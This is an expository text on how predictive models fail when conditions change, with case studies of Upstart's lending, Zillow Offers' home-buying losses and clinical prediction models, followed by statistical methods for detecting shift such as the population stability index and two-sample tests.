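Upstart later tested its newer economic adjustments on the period since 2022 and reported that they would have helped considerably. Its engineers already knew what had happened in those years, so the next unusual period will be a harder test. For 2025, Upstart reported that its last eight quarterly groups of loans before the fourth quarter had on average returned 7.09 percentage points more than US government bonds. That doesn't show whether the default predictions were right, because a high interest rate can make up for more defaults than the model predicted.

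### The return of student loans to credit files

Student loan payments resumed in October 2023, but for another year the government did not report missed payments to the credit bureaus. When these appeared in the first quarter of 2025, the share of student debt reported as at least 90 days late jumped from below 1% to nearly 8%, according to the New York Fed's *Student Loan Delinquencies Are Back, and Credit Scores Take a Tumble* (2025). By the third quarter of 2026 it was 10.9%, but the rate at which balances became seriously late had fallen to 7.72%, from 14.26% a year earlier (Farrington, 2026, in *New York Fed*).

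FICO counted 7.1 million people with a new student loan delinquency by October 2025, and their scores had fallen by an average of 62 points since January. Lenders then faced the opposite question of whether these lower scores overstated the risk. Many borrowers had not made a payment since 2020, or ever, and FICO mentions that some didn't know how to pay and that the companies collecting the loans also had problems. A missed payment in 2025 could therefore be weaker evidence of financial trouble than one in 2019.

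The New York Fed's *Federal Student Loan Defaults Return After Pandemic Pause* (2026) estimates that 3.6 million people defaulted on federal student loans between October 2025 and March 2026. Many were also behind on other debts, including 56% of those with a credit card and nearly 40% of those with a car loan. These borrowers make up too small a part of the credit market to cause large losses in other kinds of lending.

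In 2019, only about a quarter of these people were behind on their student loans, and nearly half had not yet borrowed or had no payment due. So a lender that kept the old records and ignored the relief would have missed most of them. The pause hid some known problems, but it also kept lenders from learning how millions of newer borrowers would handle their payments.

### Warnings visible beforehand

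The relief rules were public from March 2020, and anyone who read them could work out that late payments would disappear from credit files. The size of the problem was also partly known, since about 14% of student debt had been at least 30 days late throughout 2019. Nobody could know how long relief would last or how many people would default afterwards, but a lender could have run the calculation in the table above with several guesses for each. Lenders also knew which of their own customers had deferred payments, but knew less about debts owed to others.

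In April 2021, before most of the disappointing loans were made, Federal Reserve economists published an analysis of the rise in credit scores during 2020. Driscoll and colleagues cite it as showing that relief policies were largely responsible for the rise. An analyst at Wedbush Securities gave investors a more specific warning on 22 March 2022, after the 2021 loans had been made, by downgrading Upstart's shares. According to S&P Global (2022), the reasons were that loans from 2021 were deteriorating faster than those from the three previous years and that the model had never been through a true recession.

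Student loan delinquencies were visible in published government figures even while credit files omitted them. From these figures, the New York Fed estimated that 9.7 million borrowers were behind on their payments by the end of September 2024, months before the first missed payments reached the credit bureaus.

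## Zillow Offers: price forecasts that sellers could accept or refuse

Zillow, an American property website, began buying homes in 2018 through a service called Zillow Offers. It used pricing software to help set its cash offers, made light repairs to the homes it bought and tried to resell them within months, a practice known in the industry as iBuying. Owners could refuse an offer, and they were more likely to accept when the price was too high. Zillow announced the end of the service on 2 November 2021. Its 2021 annual report (*Form 10-K*) records write-downs of $407.9 million on homes that had cost more than the company expected to recover.

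### Three separate predictions

Zillow was already known for the Zestimate, a free estimate of what a home is worth today. Zillow's *Building the Neural Zestimate* says the Zestimate covers more than 100 million US homes and reacts to the market several times a week. According to the annual report, the Zestimate's median error was 2.65% for homes listed for sale and 7.26% for other homes, so a typical error for an unlisted $400,000 house was about $29,000. The error is probably smaller for listed homes because they have an asking price, usually set by someone who has seen the home.

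A company that resells houses also needs to know what each one will sell for later. Even a Zestimate that is exactly right today doesn't indicate how fast prices will rise before the resale. Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, said on the earnings call about the closure that the business had depended on forecasting prices three to six months ahead (Zillow, 2021). Zillow had tested its ability to do this on historical data and in simulations.

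The third task is to set the offer. The buyer subtracts its costs and a profit margin from the expected resale price, then decides how hard to compete for the house. The results depend on which owners accept, and nobody can learn that from a test on past sales to other buyers.

Zillow increasingly used its estimates of homes' current value to set its offers. From February 2021, the Zestimate served as the initial cash offer for about 900,000 eligible homes in 23 markets, according to RISMedia. Inman (2021) reported that a new version in June cut the median error for unlisted homes by one percentage point, to 6.9%, and that Zillow expected it to increase the number of these offers by 30%. The gain in accuracy was real, but it applied to estimates of current value.

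### How sellers' choices turn random errors into losses

Suppose a house is worth $400,000 and a model's estimates are right on average, with normally distributed errors. The standard deviation, σ, is 5% of the value, or $20,000. The buyer offers whatever the model estimates, and the owner, who knows the true value, accepts only a higher offer. Half of the offers are too low, so owners refuse them. The other half exceed the true value by an average of

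σ × √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 × $20,000 ≈ $16,000

The buyer overpays by 4% even though the model has no bias. This is an example of adverse selection, in which the other party to a trade accepts mainly the offers that are mistaken in its favour. A test on all houses would not reveal the problem, because it would include houses whose owners would refuse the offer.

A buyer can protect itself by offering less than the estimate, and some owners will accept less than full value to avoid viewings, delays and uncertainty. The table shows the effect of both.

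| Offer | Owners who want full value: share accepting | Average price paid, relative to value | Owners who would take $20,000 less: share accepting | Average price paid, relative to value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full estimate | 50% | +$16,000 | 84% | +$5,800 |
| $20,000 below the estimate | 16% | +$10,500 | 50% | −$4,000 |
| $40,000 below the estimate | 2% | +$7,500 | 16% | −$9,500 |

If owners insist on full value, lower offers reduce the overpayment but never eliminate it. The buyer can make money only if owners will accept less in exchange for convenience and the model's errors are small compared with that discount.

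Real owners are also unsure what their homes are worth. If their estimates also have a 5% error, independent of the model's, the average overpayment in the first case falls from $16,000 to about $11,300. But according to a commentary in GeekWire, owners and their agents know much more than the model about the house, the neighbourhood and how buyers will react. A pricing algorithm can therefore show a profit on historical data but lose money in the market.

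*Why Is Intermediating Houses So Difficult* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020), the main academic study of the business, reached a similar view before Zillow's losses. It found that iBuyers sold houses quickly and earned a 5% spread, and that a simple formula based on the houses' recorded characteristics explained the prices well. The companies also chose markets where houses sell easily and automated valuations are accurate. The researchers suggest that a fast offer misses features that are hard to capture in an algorithm, which exposes the buyer to adverse selection. Their data covered 2013 to 2018, so the study doesn't measure how much adverse selection cost Zillow in 2021.

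### Errors that thousands of houses share

A company that buys thousands of houses might expect its forecasting errors to cancel out. Errors about individual houses mostly do, apart from the bias that selection adds, but an error about the whole market does not. If the two kinds of error are independent, the average error over n houses has a standard deviation of

√(σ_market² + σ_house²/n)

Averaging over 10,000 houses reduces a σ_house of $20,000 to only $200. A σ_market of $16,000, or 4% of the price, stays the same however many houses the company buys. Buying in different cities reduces it only to the extent that their prices move independently.

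Such an error can cause losses even while prices are rising. Lambert (2021), in *Zillow closes troubled home-flipping business amid a ‘decelerating’ housing market*, reports that US home prices rose by a record 19.9% in the year to August 2021. At that rate, about 6% every four months, a buyer who expects growth to continue will forecast that a $400,000 house will sell for $424,000 in four months. If growth slows to 2% over those months, the house sells for $408,000, which is $16,000 less than forecast. This would be concept shift, because the same house and the same recent price trend now lead to a different resale price.

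### From low offers to closure in 2021

Zillow's forecasts were at first too low, so its offers won fewer homes than it wanted, according to *Bloomberg Businessweek*, whose account of the year draws partly on unnamed insiders. The volumes and the analysts' sample below come from GeekWire's report on the closure.

| 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| January–March | Home prices rise faster than Zillow's models forecast |
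| March | Redfin, a competitor, begins to make more cautious offers |
| April–June | Zillow raises its offers, and its purchases more than double from the previous quarter |
| July–September | Zillow buys 9,680 homes, again more than double the previous quarter, and sells 3,032; price growth slows |
| 18 October | Zillow stops signing new purchase contracts and blames a shortage of renovation capacity |
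| 31 October | KeyBanc analysts report that 66% of 650 Zillow homes are listed for less than Zillow paid, by 4.5% on average |
| 2 November | Zillow announces the closure and plans to cut about 25% of its workforce |

Zillow had also weakened its human checks. At first, local agents proposed a price to compare with the algorithm's, and a team in Seattle vetted the offers. Under Barton, who became chief executive in 2019, Zillow reduced these roles to send offers faster and cut costs.

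Renovation then fell behind. The median time between purchase and resale grew from about 50 days for homes sold in March to 84 days for those sold in October. Each extra week added interest, tax and insurance costs and lengthened the period over which the price forecast had to stay accurate.

### What the filings show

The volumes agree with Zillow's accounts. Zillow began the third quarter of 2021 with 3,142 homes, bought 9,680 and sold 3,032, which leaves the 9,790 reported in its filing. Zillow's *Reported Consolidated Results* also gives the average result for each home sold. Subtracting the third-quarter figures from the nine-month totals gives the figures for the first half of the year.

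| Average per home sold | January–September 2020 | January–June 2021 | July–September 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale price | $319,174 | $363,615 | $386,772 |
| Purchase price | $287,370 | $316,659 | $354,482 |
| Renovation, holding, selling and interest costs | $37,483 | $28,291 | $25,209 |
| Return | −$5,679 | $18,665 | $7,081 |

Zillow still made a profit on the homes it sold in the third quarter. It had owned them for an average of 74 days, so it had bought many of them before its worst purchases. The losses were in the homes it had not yet sold, which it wrote down by $304 million, or about $31,000 each. The segment that contained Zillow Offers lost $422 million before tax that quarter, though Michigan Public (2021) described the $304 million write-down as the program's loss.

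When it announced the closure, Zillow predicted another $240 million to $265 million of losses in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had yet to buy (Zillow, 2021). The actual write-downs were $93 million, because homes had resold for more than expected, according to its February 2022 shareholder letter (Zillow, 2022). Zillow also sold 8,353 homes that quarter instead of the 5,000 it had forecast, but it still lost an average of $24,738 on each before interest (Zillow, 2022).

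The published write-down total is $397 million if the two quarterly figures are added, $405 million in the letter, and $407.9 million in the annual report. All three are far below the $569 million reported in headlines, which came from the top of the November forecast. A write-down is a forecast of resale prices, and the prices forecast here were too low.

### Explanations for the losses

Management blamed forecasting. Zillow had aimed to keep its return on each home within 2 percentage points of breaking even, but the return before interest was 5.76% in the second quarter, and the company expected a loss of 5% to 7% in the fourth. Barton told analysts that the forecasts had missed in both directions by more than Zillow had modeled as possible. When an analyst pointed out that prices were still rising, the finance chief, Allen Parker, replied that the rate of increase had slowed significantly.

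Losses from forecast errors would have grown with the business. At the end of September, Zillow's homes were on its books at $3.76 billion, so overestimating all their resale prices by 4% would cost about $150 million. Barton thought the service needed to be at least ten times as large to succeed, and the same error would then cost at least $1.5 billion. This is a good reason to close the business even if the forecasts could be improved.

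Adverse selection alone cannot explain the swing, because owners were just as free to refuse low offers in the spring, when Zillow was making money. But adverse selection may have added to the losses, because its cost is proportional to the model's error. If the error in the first example rose from 5% to 8% as the market became less predictable, the average overpayment would rise from $16,000 to about $25,500. There are no public data that can be used to separate this effect from a general overestimate of prices.

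Individual sales do not show why Zillow lost money either. Fortune (2022) describes a house near Cincinnati that its owners listed for $338,500. Zillow bought it for $350,000, relisted it for $366,000 and sold it three months later for $329,000. Zillow might have misjudged the house, overestimated the market or deliberately bid high.

Considerable evidence suggests that Zillow bid high deliberately. A person familiar with the decision told *Bloomberg Businessweek* that Zillow had raised its offers in the second quarter. Parker said on the call that, after a strong first quarter, the company had decided to grow while its forecasting process was failing to keep up with prices.

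Shareholders who sued Zillow allege that a program called "Project Ketchup", meant to help Zillow catch up with its rivals, let managers add up to 7% to the algorithm's price (summarised in U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, *Order*, 2024). On a $330,000 house, 7% is $23,100, about 75% of the average write-down per home in the third quarter. The typical increase is unknown. Some increase was probably justified while prices were rising rapidly, since the forecasts had been too low, but the same increase would make Zillow overpay once growth slowed.

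The same program allegedly cut contractors' rates and the scope of their work. Many contractors then took on fewer jobs, which would mean Zillow partly caused its renovation backlog.

The push for growth probably multiplied the losses from the forecasting error. If Zillow had bought homes in the third quarter at the previous quarter's pace, it would have bought fewer than half as many. Even with the same error on each home, it would have avoided most of the exposure that led to the write-downs.

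### The comparison with rivals

Other iBuyers faced the same market, so their results help separate the market's effects from those of Zillow's choices. Opendoor, the largest, made a small profit by its own adjusted measure in the third quarter of 2021 and announced no comparable write-down. This suggests that the slowdown did not make losses like Zillow's inevitable.

Rivals were still buying homes in the third quarter, so the difference was not simply that they had stopped. *iBuyer Market Share Rockets to New High* (2021) estimates that iBuyers bought about 28,000 homes that quarter, up from 15,000 in the second. Without Zillow's 9,680, the rest bought about 18,300, more than the whole industry had bought in the previous quarter. Bisnow, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that Opendoor and Offerpad began to pull back from purchases during the summer. Given these totals, any retreat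 must have come late or taken the form of lower bids.

Other iBuyers' margins may have shrunk along with Zillow's. Zillow's *Q3 2021 iBuyer Report* found that the median markup on homes that iBuyers bought and resold fell from 6.7% to 1.8% in one quarter. In several cities, the typical home sold at a loss. These figures include Zillow's own homes, so they are weaker evidence about its rivals than they seem.

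Opendoor's advantage did not last. In the third quarter of 2022, after mortgage rates had risen sharply, it wrote down the value of its homes by $573 million and lost $928 million overall. Its better result in 2021 is evidence that Zillow made avoidable mistakes that year, but not that Opendoor could forecast turns in the market.

### The shareholder lawsuit

The courts have not decided whether Zillow misled its investors. The lead plaintiff, Jeremy Jaeger, alleges that Zillow's purchases grew rapidly because managers were raising its offers, but that the company credited better pricing models and consumer demand. According to the law firm Hagens Berman, the judge largely rejected Zillow's attempt to have the case dismissed. In August 2024 he let it proceed as a class action for people who bought shares between 5 August and 2 November 2021. That ruling did not decide whether the claims about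 Project Ketchup are true. The case was on hold from November 2024, but Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* reports that in July 2026 a judge set the trial for September 2027.

### Warnings visible beforehand

Zillow's quarterly reports showed that the margins were thin. Even in the first half of 2021, the average return was only about 5% of the sale price, while the published median error for unlisted homes was around 7%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Zillow could learn more about a house before buying it, but they showed that Zillow had little room for a mistake shared by many houses. Buchak and colleagues had described the conflict between speed and accuracy in December 2020, and Stanford GSB reports that one of them, Amit Seru, was not surprised when Zillow Offers failed.

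Investors could also see that the good results had come while prices were rising rapidly. In the first nine months of 2020, Zillow lost an average of $5,679 per home. The homes it sold in the first nine months of 2021 had been held for an average of 72 days. At 19.9% a year, a house gains about 3.6% in that time, which on the average purchase price in the first half of 2021 is about $11,500 of the $18,665 return. The rest doesn't measure Zillow's skill, because it would have bid less in a slower market, but a few profitable quarters during a boom were weak evidence about what would happen afterwards.

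The people at Zillow who raised its offers knew that the company had earned its earlier profits on lower ones, so its track record no longer applied to what it was doing. Outsiders saw only that purchases had surged. In August, Barton presented the service's appeal to sellers in a "sizzling-hot seller's market" as a success. But owners in such a market have plenty of other buyers, so the surge was also a reason to check whether Zillow was paying too much.

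By October, anyone could compare Zillow's asking prices with what it had paid for the homes, as KeyBanc did. Zillow then owned nearly 10,000 homes and was about to buy nearly 9,000 more.

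## How often validated models lose accuracy in new settings

Zillow Offers, Google Flu Trends and the Epic Sepsis Model are well known because they failed, so they cannot show how common such failures are. Surveys that choose models for other reasons give a better estimate, and the largest ones cover medicine. In these medical surveys, models usually rank patients somewhat less accurately in a new population, and their predicted probabilities are often inaccurate. The same model's performance also varies widely from place to place.

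### Heart disease models in new populations

In *External Validations of Cardiovascular Clinical Prediction Models*, Wessler, Nelson and colleagues (2021) took a registry of 1,382 models published between 1990 and March 2015 and looked for every article that had tested one of them on other patients. They found 2,030 external validations, but 58% of the models had none. The median AUROC was 0.77 in the development data and 0.73 in the outside data.

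The survey measures each loss relative to guessing, which has an AUROC of 0.5:

change = (new AUROC − original AUROC) / (original AUROC − 0.5)

A fall from 0.77 to 0.74 is therefore a loss of 11%, which was the median change. The middle half of the results ran from a 32% loss to a 3% gain. The paper's summary reports a loss in 81% of the validations, but this seems to include validations with no original AUROC for comparison. Of the 1,147 validations with both AUROCs, 795 (69%) showed a loss.

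External validation is still uncommon in some fields. Two reviews from 2026 cover narrow topics. *Risk prediction models for hepatic encephalopathy following TIPS*, on a brain complication of a liver procedure, found twelve studies with only internal validation and four with external. *Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models*, on infections in dialysis patients, counted 14% of models as externally validated under a strict definition and 43% under a looser one.

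Published validations may be a biased sample, and they rarely show whether a model got worse or was tested on patients who were harder to rank. In *Generalizability of Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models*, Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues (2022) ran 158 validations of 104 models themselves, using clinical trial data. The median AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.64, and the median loss of discrimination was 49%, far more than in the published validations.

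Gulati's team calculated the AUROC each model would have had on the same patients if all its predicted risks had been correct, to separate errors in the models from the effect of the trials' narrow range of patients. The median was 0.68. The team attributes about half the loss to the narrower range of patients and half to errors in the models. Van Calster and colleagues' summary attributes only a third to the narrower range, but the medians suggest a larger share, since 0.08 of the 0.12 drop would have occurred even if the predicted risks had been correct.

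Calibration was also poor. The average gap between predicted and actual risk was about half the event rate, so where 10% of patients had the event, predictions were off by about 5 percentage points on average. In 91% of the 132 validations that could be checked, there was a risk threshold between half and twice the average risk at which using the model would have been worse than treating everyone or treating no one. This test is strict, because it counts a model as harmful if it does badly at any threshold in that range. At a threshold equal to the average risk, the model was harmful in only 8% of them.

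### Models that stay in one place

In *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023) examined how often models lose accuracy over time when they stay in the same place. They used the records of more than 1.6 million people, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, to predict 242 outcomes, such as a new diagnosis or an abnormal laboratory result within three months. For each outcome, they trained a new model every year and compared it with the previous year's model on the new year's patients. In 98 of 1,010 tasks (9.7%), the new model's AUROC was higher by more than 0.01 and by more than chance would explain.

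Of the 98 shifts, 62 were in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. The total of 1,010 tasks is consistent with five yearly comparisons for 142 of the outcomes and three for the other 100, which would mean 242 tasks in 2020 and 768 in earlier years. On that count, the previous year's model was out of date in about 26% of tasks in 2020 and 5% in earlier years. These rates are for models only one year old, so they may be too low for models that stay in use longer.

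The study also shows that a model can become out of date without its score falling. The old model's score dropped significantly on 72 tasks, and only 37 of these were among the 98 where the model was out of date. The model for colonoscopies, for example, scored higher in 2020 than in 2019, but a model trained on 2020 data did much better still because far fewer people were having the examination.

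The study found that 93.0% of tasks had shifted in at least one subgroup, but these subgroups were not necessarily identifiable groups of patients. For each task, an algorithm searched for patients for whom the old model did worse than the new one, and it could use the outcome itself to define the group. Suppose two equally good models disagree about 200 patients and each is right about 100 of them. If a group contains only the 100 patients the new model got right, the old model will be wrong about all of them. Ji's team tested each subgroup rule on separate patients, which guards against rules that fit by luck, but a rule that uses the outcome can still favour the new model whenever the two models differ. The 93.0% is therefore more useful as evidence that overall scores can hide local problems than as an estimate of how common those problems are.

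Clinical models seem to lose calibration faster than they lose the ability to rank patients by risk. *Systematic Review of Approaches to Preserve Machine Learning Performance* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2021) covered 15 studies of clinical models over time. Calibration got worse in all 11 studies that measured it, while AUROC or a similar measure clearly fell in only three of 12. All three used data from the same Boston hospital, and the other nine used data from several hospitals. The review included only studies that had tried to correct for a shift, so calibration probably worsens less often among clinical models in general.

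Outside medicine, *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) reports that 91% of the models tested got worse with age. The team combined four common types of model with 32 datasets, making 128 pairs. The models predicted the weather in Basel, delays at four hospital clinics, flight delays at 15 American airports and the prices of 11 American stocks. In each simulated deployment, the team trained a model on one year of data, then tested its predictions at a random later date without retraining it. They included only pairs with good initial accuracy and data without abrupt changes.

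The 91% includes everything from a gradual rise in error to a sudden collapse, so it doesn't measure how many models became useless. The 32 datasets also aren't very varied, since 26 of them cover airports or stocks. Stock prices are particularly hard for models based on decision trees, which cannot predict a price higher than any in their training data. The choice of model also mattered. On one dataset, a neural network was accurate for a year and then failed abruptly, while a penalised linear regression stayed accurate throughout.

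### Which kind of shift does the most damage

In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), Gardner, Popović and Schmidt collected 15 prediction tasks that use tabular data, such as survey answers and hospital records. They trained models on some groups, such as certain regions or types of college, and tested them on others. Accuracy fell by between 1 and 34 percentage points, with a median of 5. They included only tasks in which accuracy changed significantly, so these figures are not base rates.

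The four tasks with the largest drops were also the four in which the frequency of the outcome changed most. Across all tasks and models, the correlation between the change in frequency and the size of the drop was about 0.7. The team's measures of covariate shift and concept shift had no clear relation to the size of the drop.

Part of this result comes from using accuracy as the measure. Suppose a model correctly classifies 90% of negative cases and 50% of positive ones. If 20% of cases are positive, its accuracy is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%. If 60% are positive, its accuracy falls to 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 50% = 66%, even though the model handles each kind of case as well as before. AUROC would not change. This may be why Wessler's survey, which used AUROC, found no significant link between a large change in the event rate and the size of the loss.

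*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) argues instead that concept shift is widespread in tabular data because tables leave out variables that affect the outcome. In Ji's study, for example, the share of heart failure patients who received an inpatient consultation within three months fell from 7.5% to 1.8% when Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, stopped paying for these consultations. The payment rule was not among the model's inputs, so patients with similar inputs had a different outcome after the change.

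The two positions are partly compatible, because a missing variable can change both how common an outcome is and how the inputs relate to it. Gardner and colleagues themselves say that nearly all real shifts are mixtures in unknown proportions. The evidence does not show that one kind dominates in general.

### Models that held up

The heart surgery model EuroSCORE came to predict risks far above actual mortality, but it kept its ability to rank patients by risk despite large changes in patients and operations. Between 2001 and 2011, British and Irish patients became older, more of them had recently had a heart attack, and a smaller share of operations were simple bypasses. The ranking probably held up because better surgery and aftercare lowered the risk for most patients without much changing who was at greatest risk.

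Van Calster and colleagues describe the same pattern in models that predicted kidney injury at American veterans' hospitals. From 2003 to 2012, the logistic regression, random forest and neural network models all kept an AUROC near 0.75 but increasingly overestimated the risk.

Wessler's survey shows how four widely tested scores did in other populations:

| Score | Used for | Validations | Original AUROC | Median AUROC elsewhere | Range elsewhere |
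|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACEF | Heart surgery | 26 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.54–0.87 |
| GRACE | Acute coronary syndrome | 53 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.60–0.95 |
| CHADS₂ | Irregular heartbeat | 37 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.51–0.87 |
| CHA₂DS₂-VASc | Irregular heartbeat | 45 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.45–0.93 |

ACEF's median performance in new settings was as good as its performance in the original data. It has only three inputs: age, creatinine (a blood measure of kidney function) and how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat. None of them records a doctor's decision, and having only three leaves little room for overfitting. But simplicity alone does not explain the result, because CHADS₂ is also a short checklist and its AUROC fell sharply.

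CHA₂DS₂-VASc is an extended version of CHADS₂. By the survey's measure, CHADS₂ lost about half of its ability to rank patients by risk in new settings, while CHA₂DS₂-VASc gained almost as much. Yet the two performed about equally well in those settings, and their original results differed much more. A large loss can therefore mean that the original result was unusually high, rather than that the model performs poorly in new settings.

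Whether a model appears to hold up sometimes depends on how the outcome is defined. Between 2017 and 2018, many laboratories in Ji's data switched to a new formula for estimating kidney function and recorded the results under different codes. Models trained to predict low values under the old code appeared to fail. When the team combined six codes into one outcome, the 2017 model had an AUROC of about 0.91 in 2018, the same as a newly trained one.

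### What predicts the size of the loss

The similarity between the original and new patients is one of the better predictors of how much accuracy a model loses. In both heart disease studies, clinicians compared the two populations on points such as how and when patients were recruited and what treatment they received.

| Similarity of populations | Median change, published validations | Median change, Gulati's validations |
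|---|---|---|
| Closely related | −3.7% | – |
| Related | −9.0% | −30% |
| Distantly related | −17.2% | −55% |

These comparisons require expert judgement, and the results within each category still vary widely. A quarter of the published validations in distantly related populations showed no loss of accuracy.

The quality of the original study also matters. In *Large-scale validation of the prediction model risk of bias assessment Tool (PROBAST)*, Venema, Wessler and colleagues (2021) assessed models with a six-item checklist of common faults, such as too few events for the number of inputs or poor handling of missing data. Models with no faults had a median loss of 0.9%, compared with 11.7% for models with at least one. The gap remained after the team adjusted for differences between the populations and other factors. However, only 20 of the 556 models had no faults, and they supplied only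 28 of the validations in the comparison. Because so few models pass, the checklist is more useful for recognising a careful study than for distinguishing among the rest.

The model's age had a smaller effect. Each year between development and validation added about 1.2 percentage points to the loss. Developing a model on data from several centres rather than one made no significant difference. This fits the chest X-ray experiments, in which adding data from a second hospital sometimes made models worse.

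A model's accuracy on the original data predicts its accuracy on new data better than it predicts how much accuracy the model will lose. In TableShift, the correlation between original and new accuracy was 0.81. As with the image classifiers, this correlation is mainly useful for choosing between models.

None of these surveys measured how much a model's dependence on process features adds to its loss of accuracy. Guo's review includes some evidence from the Boston hospital, where a new record-keeping system made models worse at ranking patients. Clinical experts reduced the damage by grouping the recorded items by medical meaning, but automatic mapping of the codes did not help. This suggests that some of the models had depended on how the hospital recorded information, though the evidence comes from only one hospital.

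### Selective publication and the limits of validation

Publication bias can make models look better or worse than they are. Developers have a reason to publish favourable results. In Wessler's survey, validations published in the same article as the model showed losses about 10 percentage points smaller than validations by unconnected authors. After adjustment for other factors, the difference shrank to 5.5 points and was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance. Van Calster and colleagues warn that journals can add to the problem by requiring an external validation with every new model, because developers may report only the setting where the model worked.

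Published evidence may overstate how often models fail, because a failure at a famous company attracts more attention than a model that keeps working. Researchers who study shifts also tend to choose data where they expect to find one, as the designs of TableShift and Guo's review show. The surveys don't show how the untested models would perform. Wessler's team found that models built on larger samples were more likely to be externally validated, so the untested majority may well be worse.

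Even without publication bias, the average loss of accuracy would be a poor predictor of the loss at the next hospital. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with a model for predicting COVID-19 deaths that researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. Its average AUROC was 0.77, but the range expected for a new group was 0.63 to 0.87. The number of deaths in a new group could be from 0.23 to 1.89 times the number predicted.

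Their argument that no model is validated once and for all rests mainly on this variation. They accept that good, consistent results from dozens of varied and recent settings would be reassuring, but these would not guarantee success in the next setting or in later years. Few models come close to that standard. Of the 1,382 in Wessler's registry, 86% had no published check of their calibration in outside data.

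## Detecting a shift before the outcomes are known

du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, give the example of a bank that takes on 100 customers with an average predicted default risk of 5%. It expects five defaults within a year but cannot check this until the year is over. Until then, the bank has old loans with known outcomes (labelled data) and new loans without them (unlabelled data). Some methods use the two to test whether the inputs have changed, which the data can answer. Others estimate whether the model is still accurate, which the data can answer only with the help of assumptions about the kind of change.

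### The population stability index

The population stability index (PSI) is close to an industry standard in banking. An analyst divides an input, or the model's score, into bins and compares the share of customers in each:

PSI = Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ) × ln(pⱼ / qⱼ)

Here qⱼ is the share of customers in bin j when the bank built the model, and pⱼ is the share now. Suppose the input is income.

| Income | Old share | New share | Difference | ln(new / old) | Contribution |
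|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 30% | −0.20 | −0.511 | 0.102 |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 20% | 40% | +0.20 | 0.693 | 0.139 |
| PSI | | | | | 0.24 |

By convention, a PSI below 0.1 counts as stable, 0.1 to 0.25 as a moderate change, and more than 0.25 as a large change that may require a new model. The PSI in the example is just below 0.25, even though the share of high earners has doubled.

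These thresholds are the same for every sample size. Even if nothing has changed, the PSI averages roughly (k − 1)/m for k bins and m new customers. With ten bins and 100 customers that is 0.09, and the PSI would exceed 0.1 by chance about a third of the time. With 10,000 customers it is 0.0009, so a value of 0.05 would be clear evidence of a real change, yet analysts customarily ignore it. The PSI also depends on how many bins the analyst chooses, and one empty bin makes it infinite.

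A high PSI indicates a change but not its cause. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a new lender that enters the market and checks everyone's credit for a marketing campaign. Every file then shows an extra enquiry, so a model that uses enquiries as a sign of risk will rate everyone as riskier, although nobody's finances have changed. A model can also become less accurate while its PSI stays low, because the same inputs may now lead to different outcomes, as when pandemic relief made a clean payment record weaker evidence that a borrower would repay.

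### Two-sample tests

A two-sample test calculates how often a difference as large as the observed one would arise if the old and new cases came from the same distribution. This frequency is the p-value, and analysts usually raise an alarm when it is below 0.05. For a single numerical input, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between two cumulative curves:

Z = max |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

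F(z) is the share of cases with a value of at most z, and the maximum is over all z. With K inputs, an analyst can run one test per input and require a p-value below 0.05/K (the Bonferroni correction).

Tests on one input at a time can miss a change in how the inputs go together. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) avoids this by comparing whole cases. It uses a similarity measure, such as k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/σ), which is 1 for identical cases and close to 0 for very different ones:

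MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new)

If the average similarity is 0.6 within each group and 0.5 between the groups, MMD² is 0.2. If the groups are alike, all three averages are about equal and MMD² is near 0. To judge whether 0.2 is unusual, the analyst shuffles all the cases into two random groups 999 times and recalculates MMD² each time. If nine of the shuffles give at least 0.2, the p-value is (1 + 9)/(1 + 999), or 0.01.

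Another approach is to train a classifier on half of the data to tell old cases from new ones, then test it on the other half. If the test set has equal numbers of old and new cases, guessing would get at least 115 of 200 right only about 2% of the time, so a classifier that does this well has probably found a real difference. In Zech's study, the network that recognised the source hospital of almost every chest X-ray was a classifier of this type.

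### Tests on the model's own outputs

Two-sample tests on raw images are weak because images have so many pixels. Lipton and colleagues proposed testing the model's predictions instead. They proved that, under label shift, the frequencies of the predictions change if and only if the frequencies of the outcomes do, provided the model can tell the classes apart.

In *Failing Loudly* (2018), Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton compared this idea with others on two image datasets. They simulated ten kinds of shift, including added noise, rotated images and the removal of images from one class. The table gives the share of shifts that each test detected, by the number of new images.

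| Test applied to | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| The model's predicted probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Predictions of an old-versus-new classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Testing the predicted probabilities worked best overall, even though many of the simulated shifts were not label shifts. It also takes little extra computation, because the model already produces these probabilities. The size of the shift mattered more than the choice of test. With 100 images, testing the predicted probabilities detected 82% of large shifts but only 14% of small ones.

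### Estimating the new frequency of an outcome

If label shift is the only change, the predictions also reveal how common the outcome has become. An alarm with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 17% of patients when 10% of them have the disease. Suppose it now flags 24%. If π is the new share of sick patients, then

0.24 = 0.80π + 0.10(1 − π), so π = (0.24 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.20

The disease has become twice as common, but alarms have risen by less than 50%. A hospital can use the new disease rate to correct the model's probabilities with Bayes' rule.

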